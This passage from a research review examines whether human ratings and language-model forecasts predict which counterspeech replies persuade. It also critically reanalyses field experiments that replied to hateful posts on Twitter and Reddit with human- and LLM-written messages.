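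A later three-week trial of the same campaign included 1,514 adolescents. Some watched advertisements about damage to health, others watched advertisements about addiction, and a control group watched neutral videos.

| Comparison | Gap in effects perceptions | Gap in susceptibility to vaping at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign advertisements against neutral videos | 0.89 SD higher | 0.17 SD lower |
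| Health advertisements against addiction advertisements | 0.21 SD higher | 0.05 SD lower, not statistically significant |

The campaign again got higher ratings than the control videos, but the gap in ratings was about five times the gap in the outcome. One of the two sets of real advertisements was rated clearly higher than the other, but the outcome showed no clear difference between them. The difference in outcome was in the same direction as the ratings, so this is compatible with ratings carrying some information about advertisements that are close in effectiveness, though one comparison isn't enough to estimate how much.

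Two older papers are often cited as evidence that ratings predict persuasion. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) analysed five data sets and favoured the view that finding a message effective leads to being persuaded. That could be true of individuals even if their ratings didn't help anyone rank messages by persuasiveness. In *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements* (2013), 1,139 smokers each watched four anti-smoking advertisements drawn at random from a set of 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings by advertisement. This design is more relevant to a reward model, which has to rank messages. O'Keefe objects that the smokers reported their intentions only after watching all four, so the study can't compare the effects of single advertisements. Because the advertisements were drawn at random, a statistical model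 could in principle separate their effects, but only about 46 smokers saw each one, far too few to detect differences of the usual size.

### How much do messages differ?

Differences in persuasiveness between two versions of a message are usually small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, such as whether to tell a story, whether to stress gains or losses and whether to mention opposing arguments. For the typical choice, the average difference between the two versions was roughly 0.2 SD (a correlation of about 0.10). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the better version would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the worse version about 56 percent of the time.

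The advantage is also unreliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 95 percent prediction intervals, which give the likely range of the next similar study's result, whereas confidence intervals give only the likely range of the average. The prediction intervals typically included both positive and negative values, so a version that persuades more on average may well persuade less the next time someone uses it. Specifying conditions such as the kind of audience or topic didn't remove the problem.

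The review compares messages with each other rather than with no message, so the small differences it found don't mean that persuasion fails. Two very effective messages would also differ little. For counterspeech, the small differences are a reason not to base a reward on general rules. "Include a personal story" might be good advice on average but wrong for a given post. The small differences also make rating harder, since most of the pairs that raters see will contain replies of nearly equal effect.

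### Forecasts by political professionals

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether experts are better judges of persuasiveness than ordinary raters. They used 172 written messages on 21 political issues, including student debt and border security, from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts.

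Political practitioners and members of the public both barely beat chance at predicting which messages persuade, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). To estimate each message's effect, researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked everyone for their opinions. They then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects. Members of the public overestimated how easily other people change their minds, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Neither experience nor expertise in the issue helped, although 91 percent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages.

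This study avoids the confusion over correlations because it tested predictions of each message's effect compared with no message. It also suggests that replacing crowd workers with experienced counterspeakers would not fix a preference dataset. Experienced counterspeakers may write better replies and know the targets' needs well, but predicting which of two replies will persuade a stranger seems to be a different skill.

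### Forecasts by language models

Language models might have learned that skill from the enormous amount of human argument in their training data. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and GPT-4 predicted them as well as or better than human forecasters. An expanded version found that accuracy held up for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling results.

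The 0.85 correlation pools effects from many experiments on different subjects, and part of it may come from predicting which experiments tend to produce large effects, so it should not be read as the accuracy of a reward model. In 15 megastudies, which test many interventions side by side, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of effects, which would matter a good deal when deciding whether to send a reply at all, though little when ranking replies.

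In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate messages and exercises. The models predicted people's answers about as accurately as simple regressions did. But the language models' estimates of treatment effects were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the regressions' error.

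Choosing prompts by how realistic the answers looked made the estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Showing the models examples from similar respondents gave the most realistic answers but increased the error in the estimated effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Nobody would notice this in a deployed system without running an experiment to measure the true effect.

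Li and Ji also edited the messages. When they reversed a message's persuasive force, GPT-4o-mini predicted a smaller effect on beliefs, as it should. Its predicted effects on action changed in no consistent direction, and for a message about the scientific consensus the predicted effect rose by 3.5 points when they removed the persuasive force. The model seems to have inferred behaviour from attitudes, since belief and action correlated at 0.39 in the simulation but only 0.11 among real participants. These models are far behind current ones, whose errors may differ in size, but predicted effects still need to be checked separately from predicted answers, even in fine-tuned simulators. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and reported predictions 36 percent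 more aligned with the distribution of human answers in unseen studies. Li and Ji's results suggest that such a gain can come without any improvement in estimating effects.

A more direct test is to ask a model whether an argument would change someone's mind, then compare its answer with whether the argument changed a human reader's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports only slight agreement for every model tested, including the strongest. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement. As judges of counterspeech, they might therefore give a higher rating to a reply that repeats the man's words about flats and cites an authority than to one that tells him about two nurses on the night shift.

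Matching human raters' judgments is much easier than predicting actual persuasion. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that studies in which people pick the more persuasive of two texts measure only perceived effectiveness. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which used such comparisons, two people agreed on the more persuasive argument 56 percent of the time, while a model judge matched the human majority 72 percent of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, people who agree with each other 56 percent of the time would each side with the consensus about 67 percent of the time. By that estimate, the judge predicted the consensus only slightly better than a typical person did.

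### What training on preferences could gain

A rough calculation shows how much counterspeech could gain from selection on ratings. Suppose the possible replies to the housing comment vary in their true effect on bystanders, with a standard deviation of 2 points on the 100-point scale of warmth towards migrants (0.1 standard deviations of warmth). A system generates 16 replies and picks the one people rate most persuasive. If scores follow a bell curve, that reply's rating is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in warmth is then about 3.5 points (1.77 × 2) times the correlation between ratings and true effects across replies.

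| Correlation across replies | Expected gain over a random reply |
|---|---|
| 1.00 (ratings are perfect) | 3.5 points |
| 0.25 (what 58 percent of pairs in the right order would imply) | 0.9 points |
| −0.05 (the average O'Keefe found across 35 studies) | −0.2 points |

A trained reward model would usually do worse than this, because it only approximates the ratings.

Preferences can still help screen out very poor replies. Raters distinguished a professional campaign from dull videos, and they could presumably distinguish a reasoned reply from gibberish. But current language models rarely write gibberish, so their training would mostly involve choosing between competent replies, where the evidence that ratings predict persuasion is weakest.

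Developers would do better to ask bystanders how a reply affected their own view of migrants than to have them guess how it would affect the man who posted the comment. But the raters would have to include people whose views the reply is meant to change, and few annotation projects recruit people who post hateful comments.

The other option is to measure the effects, as Broockman and colleagues did. US political campaigns already do this. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents, or roughly 800 for each advertisement. Even that is too few to reliably compare messages with similar effects. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two replies, a researcher would need about 1,600 people to read each.

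## Field experiments with replies written by people

Between 2015 and 2022, several teams replied to people who had posted hateful or abusive messages on Twitter and Reddit, then compared their later posts with those of similar people who got no reply. The teams posed as ordinary users because people may behave better when they know they are in an experiment. All but one of the teams chose at random who got a reply.

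### Who sends the reply

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) kept the wording of the reply the same and varied who appeared to send it. He searched Twitter for people who had aimed a severe anti-Black slur at another user and selected those who regularly used offensive language, excluding minors and friends who seemed to be joking with each other. The remaining 242 users were either anonymous or appeared from their profiles to be white men.

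Munger sent nothing to 51 of them and sent the others a tweet reminding them that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them." Each account he used had a cartoon picture and a name that suggested either a white man or a black man. Some of the accounts had at most 10 followers, and others had at least 500 because Munger had bought followers for them.

Only the replies from a white man with many followers produced a statistically significant drop in slur use. Recipients used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group over the first week, 0.16 fewer over two weeks and 0.11 fewer over a month, or about three fewer slurs per person that month. After two months Munger could no longer detect an effect. Slur use also fell in the other three groups, but by smaller amounts that chance could explain. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out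 an effect from the other senders.

Among the 84 users who showed their name or face, those who heard from a black man with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day in the first week than the control group did. Splitting 84 people across five groups leaves about 17 in each, so a few of them could have produced the increase. Munger had expected anonymous users to be the hardest to influence, but the reduction in slur use appeared only among them.

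In *#No2Sectarianism*, Siegel and Badaan (2020) studied 957 users, most of them in the Gulf countries, who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. The replies came from an account named Mohammed Ahmed, which also appeared to be from the Gulf. One version only criticised the user. Others appealed to a shared Arab or religious identity, with or without an endorsement from elites such as religious figures.

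The religious appeal with an endorsement was the only version that worked consistently. Compared with the control group, its recipients posted 0.9 fewer anti-Shia tweets on the first day and 6.4 fewer between days 15 and 30 (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.1 fewer). No other version had a statistically significant effect in any period.

An effect of 6.4 tweets is suspiciously large. In the matching period before the experiment, the average user had posted only 4.9 anti-Shia tweets. The control group's count rose by 1.8, so an effect of 6.4 would require recipients' count to have fallen by about 4.6. That would mean one tweet from a stranger almost stopped them from posting anti-Shia tweets. The true effect is probably nearer the bottom of the interval.

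Siegel and Badaan also suggest that criticism may not be enough to stop people in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, where sectarian violence was part of daily life. They found no statistically significant effect there, but their estimate for the final period (6.2 fewer tweets) is almost the same as the Gulf estimate (6.7 fewer). The main difference is that the estimate for the conflict zones is much less certain, because it comes from only 157 users.

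Both experiments suggest that a reply's effect depends on who seems to have sent or endorsed it. Munger's four groups of recipients all got the same sentence, so a reward model that scores only the text would score all four replies the same.

### What the reply says

*Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021) compared different messages from a single bot account. The bot assembled replies from phrases the team had prepared, and for about six months it answered personal attacks in two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. The account had a male name and a purchased posting history, and it waited three to six minutes before answering so it would seem human.

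Some replies expressed disapproval ("please don't offend anybody"). Others appealed to norms of respectful discussion or asked for empathy with the person under attack. The researchers compared what share of each user's comments were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after.

| Reply | Users | Attacks before | Attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Appeal to norms | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
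| Appeal to empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The share fell by between a fifth and a third in the three groups that received replies and barely changed in the comparison group. All three drops were statistically significant relative to the comparison group, but the messages' effects did not differ significantly from one another.

However, this was not a randomized experiment. The comparison users came from other Reddit communities, as Bilewicz and colleagues acknowledge. The timing also favoured the bot, because it replied minutes after an attack, when people may have been at their most hostile, whereas the researchers divided each comparison user's comments into before and after at a random moment. They also included only people who commented at least as often afterwards as before, so the results leave out anyone who stopped commenting or angrily left Reddit after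 the reply.

In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) assigned replies at random. Over eight weeks from November 2020, they found English-language tweets that attacked immigrants or ethnic minorities, and team members confirmed that each one was hateful. They sent the replies from six accounts that had about 100 followers each and no visible gender, ethnicity or nationality.

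The analysis covers 1,350 users. Of these, 538 were in the control group and 259 were assigned an empathy message, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this." Another 269 were assigned a warning that friends and family could see the tweet, and 284 were assigned a picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting." The team tracked everyone for four weeks.

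Humour and warnings had no consistent effect. The empathy message had three effects worth considering.

| Outcome | Effect in SD | Effect in ordinary units | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the original tweet | +0.21 | 8.4 percentage points more likely | 2 to 15 points |
| Xenophobic tweets in four weeks | −0.10 | 1.3 fewer | 2.6 fewer to no change |
| All tweets in four weeks | −0.13 | 92 fewer | 5 to 180 fewer |

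*Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, a summary by the Immigration Policy Lab, the research group that ran the study, describes the second effect as about one-third fewer racist or xenophobic posts. This implies that over the four weeks, people in the control group wrote about four such tweets and people in the empathy group wrote between two and three.

These results are less firm than the word "clear" in that summary suggests. The team measured six outcomes for each type of message, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. After correction for this, none of the three effects in the table meets the usual 5 percent threshold, though deletion comes very close (5.3 percent). A joint test across several outcomes found an effect for empathy but not for humour or warnings.

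Hangartner and colleagues had registered in advance that they would examine xenophobic tweets as a share of everything a person posted, and that share did not change significantly. The drop in the number of xenophobic tweets should be interpreted cautiously because that measure was exploratory. On average, recipients of the empathy message wrote 92 fewer tweets, of which only about one was xenophobic. The message may have led people to tweet less without making the tweets they did write any less hostile. If a developer rewarded a model for reducing the number of hateful posts, a reply that drove someone off the platform for a month would score very well.

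### Taking the target's perspective

Many of the same researchers ran a larger experiment a year later. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) analysed what happened to 2,102 xenophobic tweets, mostly from users in the United States, and to the people who posted them. The accounts the researchers used showed only a distant silhouette of a person from behind and had about 900 purchased followers.

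The team tested three kinds of reply meant to get people to see their tweet from the target's side. In "traditional perspective-taking", the sender asked the author to imagine reading the tweet as, for example, an Asian American. In "analogical perspective-taking", the reply began with "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" and compared that experience with the target's. In "perspective-getting", the sender mentioned a friend or colleague from the group who had been hurt by receiving tweets like this. A fourth group received replies that expressed only disapproval and told them not to use such language, and a control group of 632 received no reply.

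| Outcome over four weeks | No reply | Disapproval | Any perspective message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Xenophobic share of later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Likes on the original tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Retweets of the original tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The effect on deletion is the best-supported result in the table. Perspective messages raised the deletion rate by 3.6 percentage points (0.14 SD), or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 6 points, and the effect remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

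The halving of the xenophobic share of later tweets was not statistically significant for either kind of reply, and neither was the change in the number of xenophobic tweets. Such tweets were rare and people varied greatly in how many they wrote, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. An earlier conference abstract by Derksen, under the same title, had stated that the perspective messages reduced the share of new xenophobic tweets. The published article withdraws that claim, so anyone who cites the abstract will overstate what the experiment found.

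The experiment also didn't show which message works best. Analogical perspective-taking did slightly better than the other two on several outcomes, but the differences were not statistically significant. None of the three increased deletion significantly more than disapproval did. The evidence that replying works better than not replying is therefore stronger than the evidence that perspective-taking works better than disapproval.

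Gennaro and colleagues also found that tweets that received a perspective message got about one fewer like each, a drop of 54 percent. Some of the drop came from deleted tweets, which the researchers counted as having no further likes. But if those tweets would otherwise have been about as popular as the rest, the extra deletions would account for less than a tenth of a like. Most of the drop would then have another source, perhaps readers who saw the rebuke and decided not to endorse the post. The result is only suggestive, because it loses statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The fall in retweets was not significant even before correction.

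If other people do hold back, the author gets less of the approval that might encourage him to post again. A reply could then reduce hate without persuading him, for example if the man who complained about migrants and flats noticed that nobody liked his comment.

The tweet authors' answers to the replies were much less encouraging. Of the 418 answers that two researchers classified, 13 were apologies, 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the sender, and 225 were neutral. Deletions rose, but someone who judged the campaign by these answers would conclude that it had failed. The answers overrepresent people who want a fight, because those who quietly delete a tweet don't leave one.

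### What the counts miss

Someone may delete a tweet because they are embarrassed rather than sorry. This matters less to the people the tweet targeted, since the post is gone either way. But rewarding a model for deletions would reinforce replies that shame people into deleting as much as replies that persuade them.

Hateful posts written after the reply are harder to measure than deletions, because someone has to decide which of thousands of posts are hateful. Munger counted one slur. Siegel and Badaan used a list of anti-Shia slurs. Gennaro and colleagues counted a post only if it contained a word from a list of slurs and group names and Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, gave it at least a 50 percent probability of "severe toxicity". The comment "Migrants take all the flats and none of them work" contains no slur and would probably not count as severely toxic, so all three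 measures would probably miss it, even if its author posted it every day.

If a classifier misses the same fraction of hateful posts in every group, the percentage change it records will still be about right. The greater danger is that the reply changes how people express hate. Suppose a man writes ten hateful posts a month and the classifier catches six. After a stranger objects to his language, he still writes ten, but he avoids the obvious words and the classifier catches only three. The researchers would record a 50 percent reduction, although he writes as many hateful posts as before. A reply that objects to "language like this" seems especially likely to have that effect.

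Bilewicz and colleagues detected personal attacks with software from Samurai Labs, a company that employed four of the seven researchers. In a validation set, more than 93 percent of the comments the software flagged as personal attacks were attacks. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the software missed.

Another problem is that some accounts disappear. In the perspective-taking experiment, Twitter suspended 253 of the original 2,441 users before the four weeks ended, and another 86 deleted their accounts, made them private or could not be traced. Hangartner and colleagues lost 230 accounts to suspension or privacy settings. The suspended users presumably include some of the most hateful people in the sample.

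Researchers can handle suspended users in two simple ways, but both can hide cases where a reply made someone more abusive. Suppose a reply enrages someone so much that he posts a stream of abuse and Twitter suspends him. If the researchers exclude him, the abuse drops out of the results. If they count his later posts as zero, as Munger did in his main analysis on the grounds that the person had stopped harassing anyone, they record the reply as a success.

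The available checks are fairly reassuring. Munger repeated his analysis assuming that missing users had kept using slurs at their old rate, and the first-week effect shrank only from 0.26 to 0.25 slurs a day. In the empathy experiment, accounts disappeared at about the same rate in every group. In the perspective-taking experiment, the disappearance rate was about 4 percentage points lower in the perspective-getting group than in the control group, but including the missing users with a fixed value did not change the main conclusions. Even where the rates were equal, different kinds of people may have disappeared from each group.

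Because the researchers followed accounts rather than people, even with complete data they could not tell someone who had stopped from someone who had moved to a second account or another platform. The longest follow-up was about two months, by which time Munger's effect had vanished. None of these experiments measured what the account holders thought of the group they had attacked, or whether members of that group felt any safer.

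### How far the results agree

Most estimates point towards less hate, but the effects are generally small. The experiments give conflicting evidence about what makes a reply work. Munger's sentence about "real people who are hurt" is close to an empathy message, but it had a clear effect only when it came from a white man with a sizeable following. Hangartner and colleagues got their results using accounts with 100 followers and no visible race. On Reddit, empathy did no better than disapproval. In the Arab Twitter experiment, a religious appeal had no detectable effect without an endorsement.

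The experiments dealt with different languages, targets and kinds of abuse, which may explain some of this. Chance may explain as much, because when researchers compare several small groups, one will often reach statistical significance while others with similar true effects do not.

The closest thing to a replication is the perspective-getting group in the later Twitter experiment, because Gennaro and colleagues describe the earlier empathy message as the same strategy. Messages in this group raised deletion by 0.12 SD, or about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.21 SD and 8.4 points in the first experiment. The later estimate was at the threshold of statistical significance before correction for multiple tests and well short of it afterwards. Effects often shrink when a study is repeated. The percentage points are also harder to compare because baseline deletion rates differed. The first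 experiment's figures imply that about one in five users deleted their tweet, far more than in the second, which may be partly because the first analysis still counted people who had deleted it before any reply arrived.

The second experiment found no clear effect on later xenophobic tweets, but that doesn't contradict the first. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.17 SD on the share of tweets that were xenophobic. It could easily have missed a real effect of 0.1 SD, which is about what the first experiment found for the number of xenophobic tweets. Together, the two Twitter experiments give reasonable evidence that an empathetic reply leads a few more people to delete a post, and weak evidence that it leads people to post fewer xenophobic tweets afterwards. No independent team has yet confirmed either finding with the same messages.

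Other evidence is less favourable. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024) reports on a University of Southern California study in which polite counterspeech did little to reduce engagement with hate-focused communities. That study was observational, so it can't separate the effect of a reply from differences between users who attract replies and those who don't. Bär and colleagues later ran a field experiment with replies written by language models, with different results again.

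For *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate* (2022), Windisch, Wiedlitzka and colleagues searched 36 databases and 34 websites for evaluations of any online measure against hate. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to determine whether such measures reduce the creation or consumption of hateful content. They called for more experiments, and for research on the hateful content people post and read rather than on how accurately software detects it. Their review predates the perspective-taking experiment, which strengthens the evidence on deletion but leaves open the effect on later posts.

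For someone training a model, the main obstacle is that this kind of evidence accumulates slowly. Hangartner and colleagues found between 65 and 115 suitable tweets a day. If two replies differed in their effect on later hate by 0.05 SD, half the apparent effect of empathy, researchers would need about 12,500 tweet authors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many at the same rate would take between three and a half and six and a half months.

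## Field experiments with replies written by language models

The researchers in those trials wrote a few messages and sent them to hundreds of people. A language model can write a new reply to every post at little cost. Two teams have tested such replies on Twitter (now X), and a third arranged private conversations between a chatbot and people who had posted abusive comments on Reddit.

### Tailored and generic replies

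Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether a reply works better when a model tailors it to the post. In June and July 2024 they searched Twitter for slurs and group names, then checked by hand that each post was hateful. They counted a fairly broad range of posts as hateful, including "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI." They randomly assigned the 2,778 users who wrote the posts to five groups. One group received no reply, and the other four received either an appeal to empathy or a warning about consequences, in a generic or tailored version.

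The generic replies came from ten prepared messages inspired by those of Hangartner and colleagues. One warning included the sentence "Employers, family members, and friends may see what you post online." For the tailored replies, the team used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. They prompted it to work out why the post was harmful, then write two or three short, respectful sentences about it. When someone attacked a musician with an antisemitic slur, the model wrote a reply explaining what was wrong with the word and warning that such language "can also damage your personal and professional reputation." Its reply to an anti-Muslim post contained the same phrase.

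The team sent all the replies from accounts with unisex English names and a history of harmless posts, and checked the tone of each reply. They then tracked the people in the study for two weeks. They excluded 99 people whose accounts Twitter suspended or who changed their privacy settings, and 15 who opted out when the team told them about the study. That left 2,664 people, or about 530 per group if the groups were equal in size.

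| Group | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Classifiers produced the figures in the last two columns, and both measures have weaknesses. The team examined only each person's latest posts from the two weeks, up to 100. For someone who posts 20 times a day, that covers only the last five days, so the team would miss a brief improvement right after the reply. The toxicity column shows percentage change, so a mild user whose average score rises from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as much as an abusive user whose score rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

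After Bär and colleagues adjusted for traits such as follower count and earlier hateful posts, people who received a generic warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group, a drop of about 11 percent (p = 0.022). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the replies had no effect. People who received a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a generic one (p = 0.032).

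### Did the tailored replies backfire?

The paper concludes that replies from language models are ineffective and may backfire. The 0.84 extra posts are a difference between two kinds of warning, so they don't show that either warning did worse than no reply. In the adjusted comparisons with the control group, which received no reply, all four kinds of reply had negative coefficients for hateful posts, so none appeared to increase them.

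A group that received tailored replies did significantly worse than the control group on only one outcome, deletion of the post. Tailored empathetic replies lowered the deletion rate by 2.89 percentage points after adjustment (p = 0.0345). In the raw figures, about 20 people deleted their post instead of 38. But generic empathetic replies, which the researchers wrote themselves, lowered the rate by 2.62 points (p = 0.055). If the replies did backfire, the appeal to empathy is a more likely cause than the language model.

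The number of tests is also a problem. Comparing four kinds of reply with the control group on three outcomes takes 12 tests, and comparing tailored with generic replies adds another 6. Four of the 18 p-values were below 0.05, but about one would be on average even if no reply had any effect.

A Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. The table applies it separately to the 12 comparisons and the 6, which is more lenient than multiplying every p-value by 18.

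| Comparison | Adjusted difference | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warning and no reply, hateful posts | 1.03 fewer | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| Tailored empathy and no reply, deletion | 2.89 points lower | 0.0345 | 0.41 |
| Tailored and generic warning, hateful posts | 0.84 more | 0.032 | 0.19 |
| Tailored and generic empathy, change in toxicity | 2.80 points higher | 0.048 | 0.29 |

After the Bonferroni correction, none of the 18 p-values comes close to 0.05. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings, also leaves nothing significant. Four low p-values out of 18 would still be unusual if the comparisons were independent, but two of them depend on the same low count in the generic warning group. Some of the differences may be real, but we can't tell which from these data.

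The benefit of generic warnings needs the same caution as the harms. Judging by the uncertainty of the generic warning estimate, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 1.3 hateful posts, so it could easily miss one the size of the 1.03 it found. Bär and colleagues think a lack of data is unlikely to have hidden small benefits because their sample was much larger than those of earlier trials, but they split that sample among five groups.

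An additional analysis looked at subscribers to Twitter Premium, whose posts the platform's algorithm promotes. After receiving tailored empathy replies, subscribers posted more hate relative to non-subscribers (p = 0.012), though this too is one of many comparisons. In the same analysis, the difference between tailored and generic warnings was no longer significant, even before correction (p = 0.107), but that estimate covers only non-subscribers and is therefore less precise.

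There is still no sign that tailoring helped overall. Averaged over the two strategies, people who received tailored replies wrote 8.67 hateful posts, and those who received generic replies wrote 8.62. The averages are close because recipients of tailored replies wrote about one fewer hateful post when the strategy was empathy and about one more when it was warnings. Tailored replies also did slightly worse on deletion and toxicity under both strategies.

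The trial can't fully separate the effect of tailoring from that of authorship, because people wrote all the generic replies and a model wrote all the tailored ones. The warnings also differed in content. The generic ones dealt almost entirely with what might happen to the post's author, while the model had to use part of its two or three sentences to explain why the post was harmful. A group that received tailored replies written by people would have helped to separate these effects.

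### Fewer likes on hateful tweets

*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports the earlier trial, which measured how readers reacted to the hateful tweet. Over about four weeks in August and September 2023, the team looked for Polish tweets that expressed hatred of Ukrainian refugees. For tweets assigned to receive a reply, software retrieved the three most relevant of 23 articles the team had checked, and GPT-4 used them to write a reply of at most 200 characters. The account that posted the replies identified itself as a bot.

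GPT-4 wrote 1,282 replies, and human reviewers rejected 406. They rejected 238 because the tweet wasn't hateful. The other 168, about one in six of the replies to hateful tweets, had faults such as irrelevance or made-up facts. The team posted 753 replies and compared the tweets that received them with 729 that received none. This screening weakens the randomization, because a tweet was dropped from the treated group if GPT-4 wrote a bad reply to it, while similar tweets stayed in the control group, where no replies were written.

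The main outcome was new likes divided by new views. Among original tweets (not replies) with at least 10 new views, the rate was 3.5 likes per 100 views without a reply and 2.7 with one.

| Hateful tweets compared | Change in likes per view | p |
|---|---|---|
| Original tweets, at least 10 new views | −23% | 0.027 |
| Original tweets, at least 100 new views | −8% | 0.279 |
| Replies to other tweets, at least 10 new views | +8% | 0.775 |
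| Replies to other tweets, at least 100 new views | −16% | 0.148 |

Only the first result is significant, and the p-values seem to come from one-sided tests, which count only a decrease as evidence. That would explain why an 8 percent increase has a p-value as high as 0.775. A two-sided test would give about 0.054 for the first result, before correcting for testing four sets of tweets. Podolak and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.003 from repeatedly resampling the control group, but this method overstates the certainty because it ignores sampling error in the average for the treated tweets.

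The treated and control groups may also have differed before the bot replied. A quarter of the original tweets in the control group gained more than 1,701 views; in the treated group, the threshold for the top quarter was 606. One short reply from a bot probably didn't cause such a large difference. The control group may have contained more tweets by popular authors, whose followers might like posts at a different rate.

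Even a reliable drop in likes would be weak evidence about the comment's author, and Bär and colleagues criticise the study for measuring only secondary outcomes. Likes are more relevant to the effect on bystanders. If the woman's answer made readers less willing to endorse the comment about migrants and flats, newcomers would see less support for it. Gennaro and colleagues also recorded fewer likes after a reply, so the two trials agree on the direction of the effect, though neither result is firm. We still can't tell from a withheld like whether the reader thinks better of migrants or just wants to stay out of an argument.

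Responses from other users, by contrast, increased. Not counting the bot's own replies, original tweets with at least 10 new views drew about 8 responses per 1,000 views if the bot had answered and about 3 if it hadn't (p = 0.001). Nobody classified these responses, so they could be defences of refugees, further abuse or insults aimed at the bot. Tweets drew more responses when the bot's answer linked to an article than when it didn't, but likes per view were about the same. GPT-4 selected which answers included a link, so the difference in responses may be due to the kind of tweet rather than the link.

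### Why these results differ from earlier trials

Bär and colleagues had expected their generic messages to work because similar ones had worked before. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in deletions, since the two experiments' intervals for empathy don't overlap. The interval runs from 2 to 15 points more deletions in the experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, and from about 5 points fewer to almost no change for the generic empathy messages of Bär and colleagues.

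The trial gives little support to the explanation they favour, though it is plausible. They suggest that Twitter has become more hostile, so people who post hate have less reason to fear the consequences. Warnings depend on that fear, yet generic warnings did better than empathetic replies. There was also no clear sign that people had stopped deleting posts. In the control group, 7.13 percent did so within two weeks, compared with 5.1 percent within four weeks in the earlier experiment by Gennaro and colleagues.

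The wording also differed. The earlier empathy messages named the group under attack, while the generic ones in 2024 contained statements such as "Words matter" and requests to be kind. This could explain why generic empathy failed, although the tailored replies often named the group and deletion was just as low after those.

Recipients may also have noticed that a machine was writing to them. Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026), a group of researchers and practitioners, warn in *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* that generated replies can seem robotic or impersonal, and may then fail to persuade or backfire. Bär and colleagues suggest this too, but they didn't measure whether anyone recognised the tailored replies as generated. The generic replies, with lines like "Let's choose to heal," also don't sound much like spontaneous remarks from a stranger.

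A randomized trial on Reddit shows that automated replies can change behaviour when people write the text, so automatic delivery alone doesn't seem to prevent replies from working. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) used a bot to answer insults with one of 35 messages written by the research team. The team also posted harmless comments by hand from the same accounts to give them a normal history. The bot's replies reduced the rate at which people posted insults. Messages expressing appreciation worked best, and some strategies didn't work. The trial addressed insults, which are a different problem from hate.

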